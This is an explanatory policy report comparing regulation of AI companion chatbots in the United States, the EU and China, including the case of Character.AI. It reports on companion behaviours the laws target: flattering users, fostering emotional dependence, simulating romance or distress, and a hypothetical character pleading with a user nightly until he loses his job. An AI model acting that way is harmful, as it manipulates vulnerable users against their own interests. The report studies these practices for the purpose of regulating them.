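No known trial has compared ending access to an AI companion suddenly with ending it gradually. A provider that had already decided to close its service could run one, since its users would lose their companions anyway. It could randomly assign users either to lose access at once or to have two months of increasingly short sessions. Six months later, independent researchers could ask both groups how lonely they were, how often they saw other people, and whether they had found another companion.

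## How the United States and Europe regulate AI companions

California, New York, Oregon and Washington have passed laws on AI companions, while the European Union covers them under its general law on AI. Unlike the Measures, none of these laws contains a general ban on making adults emotionally dependent. The state laws deal mainly with suicide, disclosure and children.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A general chatbot could therefore meet the definition.

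The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, game characters that discuss only the game, and simple smart speakers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* still predicts uncertainty over general-purpose chatbots, partly because it is unclear when repeated exchanges become "sustained". Article 2 of the Measures also uses "sustained" without making this clear.

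Operators have two main duties towards all users. They must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must also have a published protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.

If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also try to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Singer and Sheehan compare this reminder with China's two-hour one, but California does not require it for adults.

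SB 243 names no public enforcer. A person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children that year. California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which lets children use companions but restricts how the companions behave. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

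- simulating romantic interest in a child
- flattering a child excessively
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

Much of this list resembles Article 8 of the Measures, but the list protects only children. By default, operators must also turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

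Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. They can get an age bracket from the user's operating system or app store, so they do not need to see an identity document. This method is more private than the ID checks on Chinese companion apps, but a child using a grandparent's phone could get past either one.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

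SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards users known to be minors. New Californian laws usually take effect on 1 January, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion. Children therefore appear to have neither the old break reminders nor the new limits during the first half of 2027, although the suicide protocol stays in force.

### New York

New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines a companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A virtual boyfriend that never asked about feelings unprompted would arguably fall outside the law.

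New York's definition also excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for research, technical help or efficiency, so a general assistant is more likely to be exempt there than in California.

Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users, including adults, that they are not talking to a human. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, but not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Under *Section 1703*, the attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

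New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors, Article 48, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may offer only after establishing that a user is an adult. These features include flattery, claims to human emotions, and the use of personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier. A user's own statement can establish that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.

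Article 48 is stricter than the Chinese ban in at least one respect, because it bars outputs implying that the AI has a personal or professional relationship with a minor, or is an authority figure. A 13-year-old in China can practise English with a character that plays a teacher, but that role could be illegal in New York even if the character only corrects grammar.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called New York's measure the country's strongest AI safety bill for children. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum thought several categories were too broad or undefined to make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends. "Flattery" is one example,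 since a tutor has to be able to praise good work.

### Oregon and Washington

Oregon's governor signed SB 1546 on 31 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions* says the law applies to anyone who makes AI companions available in the state, but exempts basic customer service tools and AI inside video games. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, interrupt the conversation and direct the user to help.

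For minors, operators must also avoid features that drive emotional dependency or prolonged engagement. PYMNTS's *Oregon Advances AI Chatbot Law With Private Liability Provision* reports that these duties apply when a company has "reason to believe" a user is underage. Under California's SB 243, duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows the user is underage.

Oregon relies entirely on users' lawsuits to enforce SB 1546, its AI companion law. Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law* explains that the attorney general cannot enforce it, but users who suffer a loss or other injury can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation. PYMNTS notes that the law does not define how to count violations. If a character sent a teenager 50 manipulative messages, a court might award $1,000 or $50,000, depending on whether it counted one violation or 50.

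Washington's HB 2225 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, the law exempts business and gaming bots, general virtual assistants and narrow educational tools. Operators must disclose at the start that the chatbot is not human and repeat the disclosure every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

Replies under Washington's self-harm protocol can be automated or human, but they must refer users to crisis resources (Mayer Brown, 2026). When users are minors, operators must take reasonable measures against techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, such as mimicking a romantic partnership (LexBlog) or simulating distress (BillTrack50). A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection act, which allows private lawsuits and action by the attorney general.

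| Law | In force | Main duties towards adults | Main extra protection for minors | Who can act | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | AI notice if users might be misled; suicide protocol | Break reminder every three hours | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Children's protections if age is not determined | No simulated romance; time limits | Prosecutors; harmed children | Up to $15,000 per child per violation; actual damages |
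| New York Article 47 | November 2025 | AI notice every three hours; suicide protocol | None | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York Article 48 | January 2027 | Age check before "unsafe" features | Twelve banned features | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Suicide protocol | No features that drive dependency | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
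| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | AI notice every three hours; suicide protocol | Hourly notice; no simulated romance | Users and attorney general | Remedies under consumer law |

According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), complying with California's SB 243 does not ensure compliance in Washington and Oregon, which have stronger rules on manipulation. More state laws are likely, as Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* (2026) counts 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in 2026.

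### The federal government

Congress has not passed a law on AI companions. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bipartisan bill to protect children from chatbots, but ABC News reported in October 2026 that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess and limit the risks of chatbots that act as companions. The commission used a power to study an industry, so it was not accusing the companies of breaking the law. Nearly a year later, Just Security reported that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

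The federal government has also discouraged state regulation. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that an executive order does not override state law, though an act of Congress could. The order may still make the companion laws less certain, particularly those that restrict what a chatbot says, which invite free-speech challenges.

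States can also use general consumer law. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Such suits could protect adults the companion laws don't cover, if a state can show deception or another breach.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for companions. Two of its articles are the most relevant.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

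The same article bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again with conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm. It does not list loneliness, and although a lawyer could argue that loneliness is a social situation, the Act's examples of such situations are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

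Article 50 requires providers to design AI that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. This duty starts on 2 August 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. National authorities enforce both articles. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and 15 million euros or 3% for a disclosure failure. For large companies, the higher figure applies.

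A companion therefore does not break the AI Act merely because a user depends on it. It might break the Act if it pleaded with a user every night until he lost his job through lack of sleep, because the Act covers harm that builds up over time. The authorities would still have to show that the pleading was manipulative and changed what he did. Other European laws can apply too, as Italy's data protection order against Replika showed.

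### Four hours a day with an AI partner

Suppose a 45-year-old man talks to an AI girlfriend for four hours every evening and never mentions self-harm.

In China, the company must give the user the AI notice and the two-hour reminder that Article 18 requires, but he may keep talking. Four hours of use a day does not by itself put the company in breach, but inducing his dependence could, depending on how officials read item 5 of Article 8.

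Under California's SB 243, he might not be told that he is talking to an AI, because a reasonable person would not mistake a product sold as an AI girlfriend for a human. The company must have a suicide protocol, but nothing he says triggers it. The law does not require the company to remind him to take breaks or prohibit it from having the character beg him to stay. If he became dependent, he could sue under the law only if he showed that a violation had injured him.

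From July 2027, if the company admits children and has not determined his age, it would have to treat him as a child, with no simulated romance and a limit of two hours a day. The company would have a strong reason to check his age, after which he could return to four hours. Any protection he gets is incidental, because it depends on what the company knows about his age and not on how he is doing.

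In the EU, a company that offers an AI girlfriend must make sure a user knows she is AI, unless that is obvious. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, four hours of use would matter only as possible evidence of harm from a manipulative technique.

Of the three sets of rules, only China's directly address his dependence, but they do not define dependence, so they do not guarantee him better protection.

### Review before launch and liability after harm

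Just Security contrasts China's assessments and app-store checks with American duties that authorities and users enforce once a product is operating. The American approach may miss deeper harm until somebody is hurt and a family sues. The Chinese approach can push companies into quick, blunt decisions while the rules are unclear, and users then lose services they rely on.

Singer and Sheehan compare liability with the approach in China's draft rules. Liability lets companies choose their own safeguards, knowing they may have to pay if something goes wrong. China prescribes more of the safeguards and relies on officials to supervise them. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may suit continuing harm to individuals, while prescriptive rules may suit larger-scale threats. They add that neither model had been tested at scale.

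Emotional dependence fits that division badly. It harms individuals, which favours liability, but a court would struggle to establish whether a companion caused a user's loneliness, just as researchers have. Users who are attached to their companions may also not want to sue.

Liability works better when the duty is specific and damages do not depend on measuring the harm. Baker Botts says Oregon's law changes companies' calculation from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay". Thirty successful claims at $1,000 each would cost a company about as much as the highest fine under the Measures. China's main advantage is that it can suspend a service before anyone proves an injury in court.

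The two models are also becoming more alike. Like China, SB 1119 requires a risk assessment before an operator launches or substantially changes a companion chatbot. The operator keeps the assessment instead of filing it with the state, but from 2029 an independent auditor must check compliance and the attorney general receives a summary. A Chinese provider writes its own report, so California's audit could be the more independent check. But companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audit until 2032. MiniMax took in about $116 million in the first half of 2026, so at its present size it would not need an audit for Talkie until then.

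Just Security advises the United States against copying China because the two countries' institutions and speech environments are too different. It recommends a federal law that treats emotional dependence as a separate risk for people of all ages and regulates product design. Such a law would fill the gap in the 45-year-old's case, but Congress would face the same problem of defining dependence.

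### Character.AI

American users have also lost companions that no law banned. In October 2025 Character.AI, facing lawsuits from several families, announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce that further. No American companion law required the company to exclude minors, so, as with the Chinese chatbots, a company under legal pressure removed more than it had to, although Character.AI gave teenagers a few weeks of limited access first.

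The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The lawsuits and the company's finances may both have contributed to its failure, but it is unclear how much each mattered.

During Character.AI's bankruptcy, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will continue and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under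 18.

Adults may therefore keep their characters, but an owner they did not choose could later change the model or close the service. California's two laws and New York's Article 48 do not require operators to notify users before shutting down a companion. The Measures require notice but set no minimum period.
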